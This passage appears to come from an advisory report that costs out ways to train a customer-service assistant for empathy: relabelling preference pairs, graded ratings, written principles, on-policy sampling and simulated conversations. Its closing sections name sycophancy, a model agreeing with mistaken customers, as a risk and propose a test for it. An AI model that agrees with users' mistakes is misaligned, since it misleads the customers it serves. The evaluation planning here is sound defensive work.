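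Labels that record only which reply is better can't show that a warmer reply matters far more to a customer closing his late father's account than to one tracking a parcel. Three people could rate both replies in 2,000 pairs for how much each would help or upset the customer, which would take 200 hours for 12,000 ratings at a minute each. A reward model trained on these ratings could then score the other 96,000 replies, and the company could use RPO or Cardinal DPO to train its model to match the score difference within each pair.

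**Written principles.** If all the existing replies are curt, relabelling them only teaches the assistant to prefer the less curt ones. The company could instead write ten sentences about how its assistant should treat customers and follow Maiya and colleagues' method. For 10,000 prompts, this takes 10,000 replies from a teacher model and 10,000 from the assistant, with no labels or judge calls. The assistant may pick up the teacher's other habits, including any tendency to agree with customers.

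**On-policy sampling.** The assistant may already sometimes write better replies than those in the dataset. To check, the company could sample eight replies to each of 500 prompts and have the judge score them along with the dataset's preferred replies. This takes 4,000 generations and 4,500 judge calls. If the best of the eight usually outscores the preferred reply, new samples are worth the money. If all eight are usually poor, the written principles should come first.

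Eight responses per prompt is a realistic number. *WildTrace* (2026) sampled the same number for reinforcement learning when it repeated Olmo 3's three training stages. For 10,000 prompts, the company would need to generate and score 80,000 responses, whether it used GRPO or DPO in rounds. The two methods did about equally well in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, so the company can reasonably pick whichever its engineers find easier to run.

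Judge calls are fairly cheap. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning run that made five passes through about 320 training prompts and cost roughly $12 in judge fees. At the same cost per prompt, one pass through 10,000 prompts would cost about $75, although a different number of samples or longer conversations would change this. The task was following complex instructions, and the average rubric score on the validation prompts rose only from 0.756 to 0.795. The training score began to fall after the third pass, so more judge calls don't guarantee a better model.

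If empathy depends on what happens several messages later, the company needs whole conversations with simulated customers, as in RLVER. With 500 scenarios, four conversations per scenario and eight assistant replies per conversation, one pass requires 16,000 each of assistant replies, customer messages and judgements of how the customer feels.

| Option | Human labels | New generations | Judge or reward-model scores |
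|---|---|---|---|
| Use the existing pairs unchanged | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Relabel the pairs, comparing in both orders | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Collect graded ratings for 2,000 pairs | 12,000 | 0 | 96,000 |
| Build 10,000 pairs from written principles | 0 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Sample eight replies to each of 10,000 prompts | 0 | 80,000 | 80,000 |
| Simulate 2,000 conversations | 0 | 32,000 | 16,000 |

The table leaves out the cost of testing and the 1,000 judgements for the initial check. If that check finds clear differences in empathy within pairs, I expect relabelling to be the best place to start, because it needs no new replies and the company can stop there if the results are good enough.

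Whichever option it picks, the company should test for sycophancy, which OpenAI missed. It could repeat Ibrahim and colleagues' test of sad and mistaken users on both the old and new models, using 400 factual questions about its products, each written in four versions. That takes 3,200 generations and 3,200 judge calls, far fewer than most of the training options need. If the new model agrees with mistaken customers more often than the old one, the company shouldn't release it, even if customers in a trial like it better.
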